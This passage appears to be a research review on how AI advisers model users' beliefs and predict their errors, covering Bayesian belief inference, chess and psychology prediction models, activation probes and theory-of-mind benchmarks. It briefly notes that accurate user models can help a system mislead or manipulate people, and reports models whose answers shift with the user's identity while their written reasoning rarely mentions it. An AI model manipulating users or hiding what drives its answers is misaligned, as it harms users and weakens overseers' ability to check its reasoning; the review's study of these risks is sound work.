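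The tests of CLIPS used 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors. Given both the person's instructions and actions, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for 100 human raters. Its average was 0.55 with only the instructions and 0.31 with only the actions. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, scored 0.29, barely better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. CLIPS also did better with both kinds of evidence in the household tasks, scoring 0.63, compared with 0.37 for instructions alone and 0.25 for actions alone.

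This is good evidence for combining words and actions, though the puzzles suited the method. The researchers wrote them to include ambiguous instructions, and CLIPS had an exact description of the rules and a complete list of goals.

### Mistakes from limited time and memory

The noisy choice formula treats mistakes as random, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern even when no false belief is involved. Resource-rationality is the view that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, so many of their errors come from reasonable shortcuts. A chess player who looks only two moves ahead, for example, will keep missing threats that are three moves away. Such errors may need a different remedy from correcting a false belief. Someone who stopped checking too early may only need a reminder to look at the remaining evidence.

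Some of the best evidence for such shortcuts comes from *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), which studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the person has to apply the rule to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model edited a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept the edited programs that reproduced that answer almost exactly.

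In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. About a fifth of the wrong answers that the programs reproduced came from rules like this, which fit some of the examples but not all. In the half of the puzzles with hand-written solutions, 41% of these partial rules fitted only the first example or first few, while 17% fitted only the last. In these puzzles, the programs for wrong answers were also 19% shorter than the correct ones. The editing method itself causes some shortening, but programs that still gave the right answer after the model edited them were only 5% shorter.

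People seem to settle for a simple rule once it fits enough of what they have seen. LeGris and colleagues could not vary how much effort people put in, but they could vary it for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI language model. When they set the model to reason less, its wrong answers came from simpler rules. Puzzle designers may tend to put the simplest examples first, which is another possible explanation for the pattern in people. The study also did not measure how much effort thinking took people, so its results are consistent with resource-rationality but do not establish it.

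### The case for writing beliefs down

Collins and colleagues prefer explicit models of users' beliefs because they expect an understanding of users that emerges as a by-product of training to be brittle. A developer can read an explicit model, see that it assumes a user sorts by size, and correct that assumption. The adviser can also show its guess to the user, who may be able to correct it. However, listing the possible beliefs takes work, and a language model can guess why a user is confused without such a list.

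Such a model can also work from very little evidence. In the sorting example, a single remark was enough because the designers had already supplied the possible beliefs and their consequences. Models fitted to people's past choices need far more data. The model also gives each possible belief a probability, and the adviser can use these probabilities to decide when to ask the user a question before explaining.

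*MalruleLib* tested nine language models by showing them a pupil's wrong answer and asking what the same pupil would answer to a differently worded problem. The models solved 66% of problems correctly themselves but predicted only 40% of the pupils' answers. Telling three of the larger models what the misconception was didn't help: they predicted 47.5% of answers correctly, compared with 49.3% when they had to work it out. So the models also had trouble reasoning consistently from a false rule, which a buggy program does perfectly every time. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, and today's best models may well do better.

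Collins and colleagues acknowledge that a good model of a person's thinking can also help a system mislead or manipulate them. This risk applies to any accurate user model, though an explicit one is easier to audit.

### When the true belief is not on the list

The biggest weakness of the approach is that Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed candidates, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose a programmer believes that sort puts the largest number first, and this belief is not on the list. They expect sort to leave [10, 9, 1] unchanged, as would someone who believes that sort keeps the original order. With the same priors as before and likelihoods of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, the adviser assigns a 91% probability to the original-order belief, which the programmer doesn't hold.

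A good follow-up question can reveal the problem. When asked about [8, 30, 2], this programmer says [30, 8, 2], which none of the three candidates predicts. The total by which Bayes' rule divides, which was 0.301 in the first example, will therefore be close to zero. Most systems use this total only to scale the results, but designers should record it, because repeated low values mean that something is missing from the list of candidates. Designers can also add a "none of these" candidate that treats every possible answer as equally probable. Its probability will rise whenever the listed beliefs fail to predict the user's answers, and the adviser can then ask an open question or admit that it doesn't know.

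The Git version of WatChat had this problem. Its list of false beliefs included one about what happens to changes marked for saving when a user switches branches, but not the matching one about unmarked changes. Chandra and colleagues noticed the gap only because people kept explaining a point that WatChat never mentioned. The repair took one line of code and about ten minutes. But a team will not always have human explanations to compare with, so it should also look at how often users reject the adviser's explanation or ask the same question again.

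The adviser's questions can also miss a belief that isn't on its list. WatChat can generate test questions with a wrong answer that only one of the 32 beliefs on its list would produce. To find people who think that sort goes by size, it suggests asking how sort would order [10, 2]. They would answer [2, 10]. (The paper's table swaps the right and wrong answers to this question.) But the list doesn't include the belief that sort keeps the original order. A programmer who believes this would give the correct answer, [10, 2], so the question wouldn't reveal their mistake.

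Even a complete list may contain beliefs that are hard to tell apart. LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs for each wrong answer that they could reproduce. When they tested their method on 148 planted errors, it nearly always found a program that gave the same answer, but it recovered the exact faulty program only about two-thirds of the time. An adviser may therefore predict the user's answers well and still correct the wrong belief. It can detect this when the user accepts the correction but keeps making the same mistake.

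Priors can also be wrong. Chandra and colleagues drew up their list of beliefs from documentation and a textbook and gave each one an equal prior, although experts are often poor judges of what confuses beginners. If an adviser keeps diagnosing the same belief and users keep rejecting the diagnosis, its prior for that belief is probably too high. Counting how often users hold each belief would correct the priors.

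These methods are harder to apply outside narrow domains. WatChat covers a small part of JavaScript, and CLIPS checks every possible goal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say will not work when there are too many. A doctor's wrong diagnosis could come from any of thousands of beliefs about diseases, tests or the patient. Collins, Wong and colleagues favour explicit models, but say that how to extend them to settings where "anything might come up at any time" is an open question. When a domain is too broad for the adviser's list of candidate beliefs to cover, the probabilities may stay spread over many candidates however many questions the adviser asks.

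### Language models that write the list

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to ease this problem by having a language model write the candidates for each case. In the ARC study, LeGris and colleagues first tried all of the roughly 16.7 million one-line changes to the hand-written solutions, which reproduced 26% of the wrong answers. The language model reproduced 52% with only 15 suggestions for each wrong answer. Over all the puzzles, it reproduced 49%. Some of the remaining answers may follow rules more complicated than the correct one, which this method could not represent, and others may follow no rule.

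*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for nearly every step. The model suggests what a person might believe or want, estimates the probabilities and drops unlikely suggestions. If the result is too uncertain, the system adds another kind of mental state or looks further back in time. It did well on several benchmarks of reasoning about other minds. However, it stops once it is certain enough, so a confident but wrong answer would not trigger a further search.

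Other researchers give the language model less to do. *BayesBench* (2026) found that language models can often identify the relevant hidden facts but do not reliably turn them into well-calibrated predictions. This is a reason to leave the arithmetic to ordinary code, as Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) do in *BALAR*. When a patient complains of headaches, for example, a language model lists what the system needs to find out, such as what triggers the headaches, and writes possible questions. It rates each possibility and each answer only as likely, neutral or unlikely. Ordinary code converts these ratings into numbers, applies Bayes' rule and picks the question with the highest expected gain. If the remaining questions can't provide the answer in time, the language model adds new possibilities and questions.

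BALAR looks for facts that the user hasn't mentioned, but the same procedure could handle false beliefs. It outperformed every alternative tested on three benchmarks, with 30.5% higher accuracy on one that consists of clinical cases.

Another option is to train a model to infer misconceptions from students' work. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) trains one model to do this and another to imitate students with a given misconception. It generates its own training data and requires the misconception, reasoning and answer in each example to agree. This checks that the simulated students are consistent, but not that real students think that way.

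When a language model can propose any belief, it may also find one where there is none. Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025), in *McMining*, gave language models sets of four to eight short programs, each set standing for one student's work, and asked which misconception the programs shared. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right for 93.3% of the sets that contained a misconception. It also found 41 misconceptions that the researchers had not planted but accepted as real. But it was right for only 59.3% of the sets without a misconception, so it diagnosed a false belief in about four in ten of those sets. The results on real students could be worse, since the same model had planted the misconceptions.

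If one student in five has a misconception, the model will correctly flag about 19% of all students and wrongly flag about 33%, so by Bayes' rule only 36% of its diagnoses will be right. An adviser that uses such a model should treat the diagnosis as one more candidate explanation and ask the user a question that distinguishes between the candidates before it corrects anything.

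## Predicting a user's choices and errors from data

An adviser can also predict a user's mistakes without working out what the user believes. Its designers collect many decisions that people have made and train a model to predict the next one. They don't have to list misconceptions, but the model's predictions come without reasons.

This approach has gone furthest in chess. People have played billions of recorded games online, a rating measures each player's skill, and researchers can use programs much stronger than any human player to judge whether a move was a mistake.

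### Maia: predicting human moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, first tested whether ordinary chess programs could predict people's moves. The usual way to make a program play like a weaker person is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. They tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading program, with different limits. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The strongest versions predicted best even for weak players, so a weakened program makes different mistakes from the ones people make.

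The chess program Maia uses the same kind of neural network as the strongest programs but learns to predict the move a person made instead of the best move. It has nine versions, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each learned from 12 million games. At their best, the versions matched 51% to 53% of players' moves, and each did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Letting Maia look ahead, which makes chess programs strong, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

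Being right about half the time is hard, because a typical position offers around 30 legal moves and even the same player won't always choose the same one. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of moves correctly, against 51.6% for the original Maia on the same positions.

Predicting whether the user is about to make a mistake is more useful to an adviser. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict chess blunders, using 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network predicted blunders better than the simpler methods they tried. It could also identify common positions in which a large share of players would blunder.

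### An average model or a personal one

Each version of Maia describes the average player at one level. An adviser usually has one particular user, who may have weaknesses that other people at that level don't share. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, therefore gave Maia further training on the games of single players, and compared each personal model with the version of Maia closest to that player's rating:

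| Games by the player | Average model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Trained on 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the average one, probably because it had learned chance patterns in those games along with the player's real habits. With 5,000 games it was better, but playing that many takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of players on Lichess, the site that supplied the data, have done so.

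A designer can model a new user with much less data by starting from what is known about similar people. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on selected players with long histories, whom they call prototypes. For a new player, the system finds the prototypes whose play is most similar, starts from a blend of their profiles, and adjusts only that blended profile to fit the new player's moves. With about 20 games per player, this raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over the average model, to 53.2%. The earlier method had needed 5,000 games for a gain of that size. Using 500 games instead of 20 added less than half a percentage point.

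The same idea works for a user's error rate. Suppose users on average get 20% of a certain kind of case wrong, and a new user has got 3 out of 5 wrong. Five cases are too few to conclude that this person's rate is 60%. The adviser can treat the average as if it were 20 earlier cases with 4 errors, which gives an estimate of (4 + 3) / (20 + 5) = 28%. If the user later reaches 60 errors in 100 cases, the estimate becomes (4 + 60) / (20 + 100) = 53%. The designers choose the weight of the average, here 20 cases, by testing which value best predicts held-out cases.

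A team can also use held-back cases to find out whether a personal model is worth having. It's safest to hold back whole games or working sessions, because decisions from the same session resemble each other, and to choose sessions that came after those used for training. The team should also leave routine decisions out of the test. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ignored the first ten moves of each game (five by each side), since players repeat their favourite openings and a model can score well by memorising them. The team should measure how well the model predicts errors separately, because its overall score could improve even if it got better only at predicting good moves. The personal chess models were better at predicting moves of every quality, including serious blunders.

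Another test is whether other users' personal models predict a user's choices as well as the user's own model does. If they do, the user's own model hasn't learned anything personal. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran 400 personal models on 100 games by each player, and the model with the most correct predictions belonged to the right player 98% of the time. When they used only blunders, the figure was 99%, so people's mistakes are evidently at least as distinctive as their good moves. This is encouraging for personal advice, but it also means that such a model can identify someone who wants to stay anonymous, as the researchers point out.

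A personal model should be compared with the best average model available. Maia-3 improved on the original Maia by 5.5 points without learning about any individual, about the same gain as adding 40,000 games of personal data to the older model. The two figures come from different test sets, so the comparison is rough. Still, a team with little data on each user should probably improve its average model first.

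### Centaur: one model for many experiments

Maia can predict only chess moves. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict people's choices in any psychology experiment that can be written out as text. They transcribed 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, on topics including memory, gambling and learning by trial and error. They then created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

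To score it, they used the average negative log-likelihood:

score = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower is better. A model that gives the actual choice a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 scores 2.30, so confident mistakes cost a lot. Accuracy would miss this, because it counts only whether the top prediction was right.

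On participants whose data it had not seen, Centaur scored 0.44. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks scored 0.56. The scores are easier to compare when turned back into probabilities (strictly, geometric means):

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
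| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options where similar tasks had two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new kind of task | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. But as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, each specialised model had one set of parameters for everybody, whereas psychologists normally fit such models to each person. The result therefore doesn't show that Centaur would beat a specialised model fitted to the individual user.

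Their main criticism is that predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. They used a task with two options, where one pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts "same as last time" will be right on most trials, because people mostly repeat their choices, but if it played alone it would never switch options after the swap. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, though the choices in this task came from a simulated learner, not from people. When it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. On a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model did better than Centaur both at predicting people and at behaving like them.

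Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own, and reported that in a task about when to explore, it earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more turns left. The disagreement matters most to a team that wants to test its adviser on simulated users. It matters less if the adviser only has to predict the next step, because it can look at what the real user has just done.

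Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was ignoring the task instructions. For the four tasks it predicted best, they either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, although it did best with the original instructions. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns instead of understanding the task.

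The false order is weak evidence for this, because the record showed participants pressing other keys, and a good predictor of people should predict that they will keep doing so. In a more worrying test, Centaur was given only the keys that participants had pressed, and it still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. It can evidently predict choices fairly well from habits such as repeating or alternating. An adviser that relied on such habits might predict a user well for weeks and then fail when the work changed.

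Critics in a news story by O'Grady (2025) for *Science* also noted that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can. A model with that flaw might not predict that a user will forget something, and forgetting is one of the more common reasons people need advice.

### Simulating named individuals

A digital twin here is a model meant to answer or act like one particular person. In the best-known attempt, Park and colleagues built language-model agents of 1,052 people from interviews and surveys. Hanna (2026) reports in *Amadeus* that, on survey questions withheld from the agents, they matched participants' answers 86% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

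The 86% score measures the agent's accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people give the same answer two weeks later 80% of the time, an agent that matches 69% of their answers scores 69 / 80 = 86%. Dividing by people's own consistency is sensible, since their answers can't be more predictable than they are consistent. But the score alone doesn't show how much the agent has learned about the individual, because a model of the average person would also get many answers right.

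Hanna tested this more directly with models of eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. The models learned only from games against people outside the group. Hanna then had the models play each other thousands of times and compared those games with 1,609 real games between the eight players. One method gave each player a learned profile in place of a rating, and mainly made the share of wins, draws and losses more realistic. The other adjusted how likely each player was to choose each of the five most probable moves. It made the choice of openings much more realistic but hardly changed the results of the games.

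With the second method, Hanna also tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players. The correct assignment matched the real openings best, so the models had captured something specific to individual players. Openings are a favourable test, though, since top players prepare them and often reuse them.

A twin can evidently be accurate in one respect and not in another. An adviser needs a twin that correctly predicts the user's errors, and neither the survey score nor the choice of openings measures how well it does so.

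### Models that expect people to be rational

A team without data on its users might ask a language model what those users are likely to do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this approach on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a sure $5 or a 50% chance of $10. In the simple sense they use, a perfectly rational player picks the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

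People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rational ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But when GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choices and only 0.61 with the real ones. With step-by-step reasoning, the other models tested (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3) also predicted more rational choices than people made. Without it, their predictions followed the rational choices less closely, but most were also worse at predicting people. Oddly, when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to people's real choices than its predictions about people had been.

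The second half of the study reversed the task. Liu and colleagues showed the models 47 choices between sets of sweets and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. Like the models, people assume that others are rational when interpreting their choices, even though they don't choose rationally themselves.

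This makes the fault hard to notice. A designer who reads the model's guesses about users will find them plausible because the designer would have made the same ones. An adviser that relied on these guesses would tend to predict that users will answer correctly, and so fail to warn them when they were about to make a mistake.

It is unclear whether current models still do this. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) is more recent, but it names models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also tested the models' own choices rather than their predictions of people's choices. On questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, larger and newer models answered more like people. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, they answered more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten of these right, while its predecessor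 got only two. If a model uses its own reasoning as a guide to the user's, it may therefore be getting better at predicting the user's preferences but worse at predicting their errors of judgement.

Before using a model, a team can have it predict what users chose in past decisions with known best answers, then compare how often it predicted the best answer with how often users chose it. If those rates are 95% and 70%, the model overestimates how well users choose. Training on real choices can help. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's choices in experiments, predicts such choices better than Llama does.

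### Does the adviser need to know why?

Suppose a model predicts that a chess player will probably take a pawn and lose a knight. The player may not see the bishop guarding the pawn, may miscount the exchange, or may be in a hurry. A player who misses the bishop needs to be told about it, and one who miscounts needs help with the counting. The prediction is the same in all three cases, so an adviser that predicts moves very accurately could still give useless advice.

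*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur only predicts how a story about a participant continues, and doesn't take part in the experiment itself. These are good reasons not to call Centaur a theory of the mind, but weaker reasons not to use such a model in an adviser, whose job is to watch someone and predict what they will do. Namazova and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, accept that an opaque predictor can be valuable. They compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

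The best reply to the objection is that an adviser first has to decide where to step in, and prediction is enough for that. Suppose a doctor reads 200 scans, gets 20 wrong, and has time to look again at only 40. Choosing those 40 at random would cover about 4 of the errors. A model that picks 40 scans containing 14 of the errors would more than triple that number, even if it can't identify what caused them. The advice can be as simple as "check this one again". Such a model can also supply the foil for an explanation, meaning the alternative the user would probably have chosen.

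Predictions can also guide what to teach. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest looking for blunders to which a player's personal model assigned a higher probability than the average model did. The player tends to make these errors and others at a similar level often avoid them, so they are probably fixable. The researchers haven't tested whether practising on such positions helps.

Predicting a user's errors has limits. Knowing that the user will probably err is of little use if the system would get the same case wrong. This rarely happens in chess, where programs are far stronger than people, but it does happen in medicine. Advice also changes how users decide, so if it works, a model trained on people deciding alone will gradually become outdated, and the team will have to keep collecting new decisions. Telling users to check a case again won't help if they still hold the false belief that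 led to the error.

For those users the adviser does need a reason, and a good predictor can help to find it. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Turned into a formula, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that also penalises complexity, while Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule left a good deal unexplained.

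They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations brought the score down to 71.7, as good as Centaur's, with a formula that people can read. Designers of a system like WatChat could find gaps in its list of users' false beliefs the same way, by looking for errors that a trained model predicts but no belief on the list explains.

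## What language models infer about the user in conversation

If someone asks a chatbot how to style their hair for a formal event without saying whether they are a man or a woman, the answer will usually suit one better than the other. A language model infers things about its user even if nobody has given it a list of the user's possible beliefs or trained it on the user's past decisions. An adviser built on a language model therefore has some kind of user model from the start, and its designers need to find out what that user model contains and how it affects the advice.

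The user model can be in the text of the conversation so far, which the language model processes again before each reply. The software around the language model can add to this text. For instance, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, adds the email address of the user's account. The user model can also be in a stored memory or a written profile. Typically, a language model writes these by taking notes on the user from old conversations, and the software inserts the notes into later ones. Anyone with access can read these texts, but part of the user model may exist only as activity inside the neural network, which nobody can read without special tools.

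### Reading the user model inside the network

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built one of the first such tools for ordinary users. They looked for four traits inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. First they had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played a given part, such as an adolescent. They ran each conversation through the chat model, added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another trait), and recorded the network's activity at that point. At each layer of the network, this activity is a list of 5,120 numbers. A linear probe turns the list into a probability:

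P(trait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum of weight × activity over all 5,120 numbers))

Training sets the weights. The best probes were right for 94% to 98% of the conversations held back for testing.

Probe weights can also change how the chatbot represents the user. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's message and added a multiple of their weights to the chatbot's internal activity, so that it would respond as if the user were, for example, poorer. For each trait, they asked the chatbot 30 questions under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 correctly matched answers to settings 93% to 100% of the time. Before this change, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

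They then built a dashboard that showed the four traits beside the chat and let people change them, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. A dashboard that always showed an adult woman with a degree would have been right more than 80% of the time, because all the participants were adults with a degree and 11 were women.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on the probes' accuracy too. It compares them with a simple classifier that sees only which words and letter sequences a conversation contains:

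| Trait | Probe inside the chatbot | Words and letters only |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The role-played users' wording revealed who they were, so we can't tell from these figures whether the chatbot had formed a picture of the user. The steering tests are better evidence because changing the chatbot's internal activity changed its answers, though possibly by shifting the topic or style of the reply. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, the same group has since reported similar user models in several open chatbots.

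Real conversations reveal less about the user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Kimi, a language model, had to identify people's traits from their conversations. For most traits, including age and education, it did no better than always guessing the most common group. Probes on two other models did better than that, but only in some of the later layers.

An adviser acts on its guess about the user even when the guess is wrong, so designers may care more about the guess than about the user's actual traits. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a tool to recover how a model would answer questions about its user. After each of about 50,000 conversations, they asked the model multiple-choice questions on 13 traits. They compressed the model's internal activity at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and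 gave a copy of the model these numbers instead of the conversation. They then adjusted the compression through training until the copy's answers came close to the original's.

Editing the 128 numbers also changed the model's guesses. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, these edits switched the answer about the chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% for edits of the same size to the raw activity. The edits to the 128 numbers also switched 37% of the answers about other traits, so nobody can yet reliably adjust one trait without changing others. Such edits can also affect whether a model refuses a request.

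Holmov and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on messages that opened with an artificial cue about the user. These probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. A team that wants to read its adviser's user model should therefore train and test its tool on real conversations. It should also check what the model assumes by default, because all three models in the study tended to assume a male, European, middle-income user without political views.

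Information about the user can influence a language model's replies even when the model doesn't mention it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, told 24 models who their user was and gave them unrelated tasks. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, 22 of the models were less confident in predictions of their own behaviour than with an unknown user. Across many well-known AI researchers, the average shifts in Claude's answers were small, around 1.5 percentage points for confidence. The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3% of their written reasoning, compared with 64% for the older GLM-4.6. Reading an adviser's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check what it assumes about the user.

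Most of the traits in these studies describe what sort of person the user is. Holmov and colleagues included a few that would help an adviser tailor its reply, such as how complex the user's reasoning is and what kind of evidence they prefer. None of the traits is a specific false belief, such as the idea that a chronic ear disease always involves a hole in the eardrum.

### Testing whether models can infer beliefs

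Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends. Psychologists test it in children with short stories, which researchers have adapted for language models. In a typical story, Alice puts a ball in a box while Bob watches. Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. The model has to predict where Bob will look for the ball.

The best models now answer such questions well. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 399 stories with several questions each and counted a story as correct only if every answer was right. Claude Opus 4.7 got 93% of the stories right from the text alone, compared with 76% for people. Even the older GPT-4o got 79%.

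A right answer doesn't prove that the model has kept track of everyone's beliefs. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, had models write out what each character in 895 stories believed, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. They compared these lists with reference lists using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's listed beliefs that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference beliefs that the model found. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score, which combines the two, at 62%, although it answered 81% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B came second at writing out beliefs but last of nine models at answering questions. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still recorded that a character knew of an event that happened while that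 character was absent.

The exact scores depend on how the answers are marked. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and its lists had scored only 73% against those of human annotators. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge of which beliefs matched, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. In a separate task, models had to label who had access to each piece of information, and they were right only 56% to 75% of the time. An adviser particularly needs to know which information its user has access to.

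### Testing whether models use what they infer

Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, tested 14 models on real dialogues from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade people to give to charity. In the first task, a model read part of a dialogue and chose which of four descriptions fitted a speaker's state of mind. In the second, it saw only a description of what the speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt and knew, and how much they trusted the other person. From this it had to choose which of four continuations of the dialogue was consistent with that state. These are average scores over the three kinds of dialogue:

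| Model | Infer the state of mind | Choose the continuation | Same, with unrelated wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 84% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 29% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 16% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98% | 11% | 81% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can infer mental states but can't use them to predict what people will say. The scores don't quite fit that explanation, since a model that ignored the description could get 25% by guessing. Something about the wrong options must have led the models to choose them. GPT-4o wrote the options, and other models may judge plausibility similarly.

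The evidence that people can do the second task is limited. A professional counsellor got all 20 sample questions right, and an expert who co-wrote the paper got 16, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Yadav and colleagues had already discarded nearly half of the questions for this task, largely because the checkers disagreed. The task is also harder than an adviser's, because an adviser can see the conversation, and models did better as Yadav and colleagues restored more of the dialogue.

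Still, the contrast between inferring and using is a good reason to be wary of story tests. The reader of the ball story is told who was in the room, whereas an adviser often has to guess what its user has seen or read. The story also comes with a question about Bob's belief. Real users rarely ask what they are wrong about, so the adviser has to notice unprompted that a false belief is causing trouble and then work out how to correct it.

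Story tests can help rule systems out, because a model that loses track of what Bob saw will probably lose track of what a patient knows. The arithmetic test described earlier, in which models had to predict a pupil's next answer, is closer to an adviser's work.

### Keeping a record of the user's beliefs

In story tests, models often make the mistake of answering with information the character doesn't have. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) tries to prevent this by keeping an explicit record of each character's beliefs. For each event, the system works out what each character could observe and updates that character's beliefs from those observations alone. It then derives what the character will do from their beliefs and goal. Finally, it rejects any answer that requires a character to know something they could not have learned.

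GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6% on five story benchmarks when it answered directly and 95.6% with UserHarness. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, went from 45.9% to 95.0%. The best average, 95.9% with Claude Opus, was 13.5 points above AutoToM's. AutoToM is the system described earlier in which a language model proposes and weighs a person's possible beliefs.

Just telling a model to organise its reasoning around observations, beliefs and goals worked much less well. GPT-5.4 reached 77.7% this way, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 50.7% to 37.6%. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from rules outside the model that keep unobserved facts out of the record. Such rules work well for stories that specify who saw what. Qian and colleagues haven't tried the system with real users, whose observations don't come as a list of events.

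An adviser could still use the format. If a user asks about a lease, it could separately record the lease's terms, the clauses the user has quoted, and what the user seems to think the clauses mean. It would then be less likely to leave out a clause the user has never read. Whether this improves advice remains to be tested.

### Asking before answering

Where the record has a gap, the adviser can ask. Expected information gain, the measure used earlier to choose questions about a programmer's beliefs, counts any reduction in uncertainty. In deciding whether to ask at all, what matters is whether the answer could change the advice. Decision theorists call this the value of information:

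value of asking = expected value of the best advice after the answer − value of the best advice now

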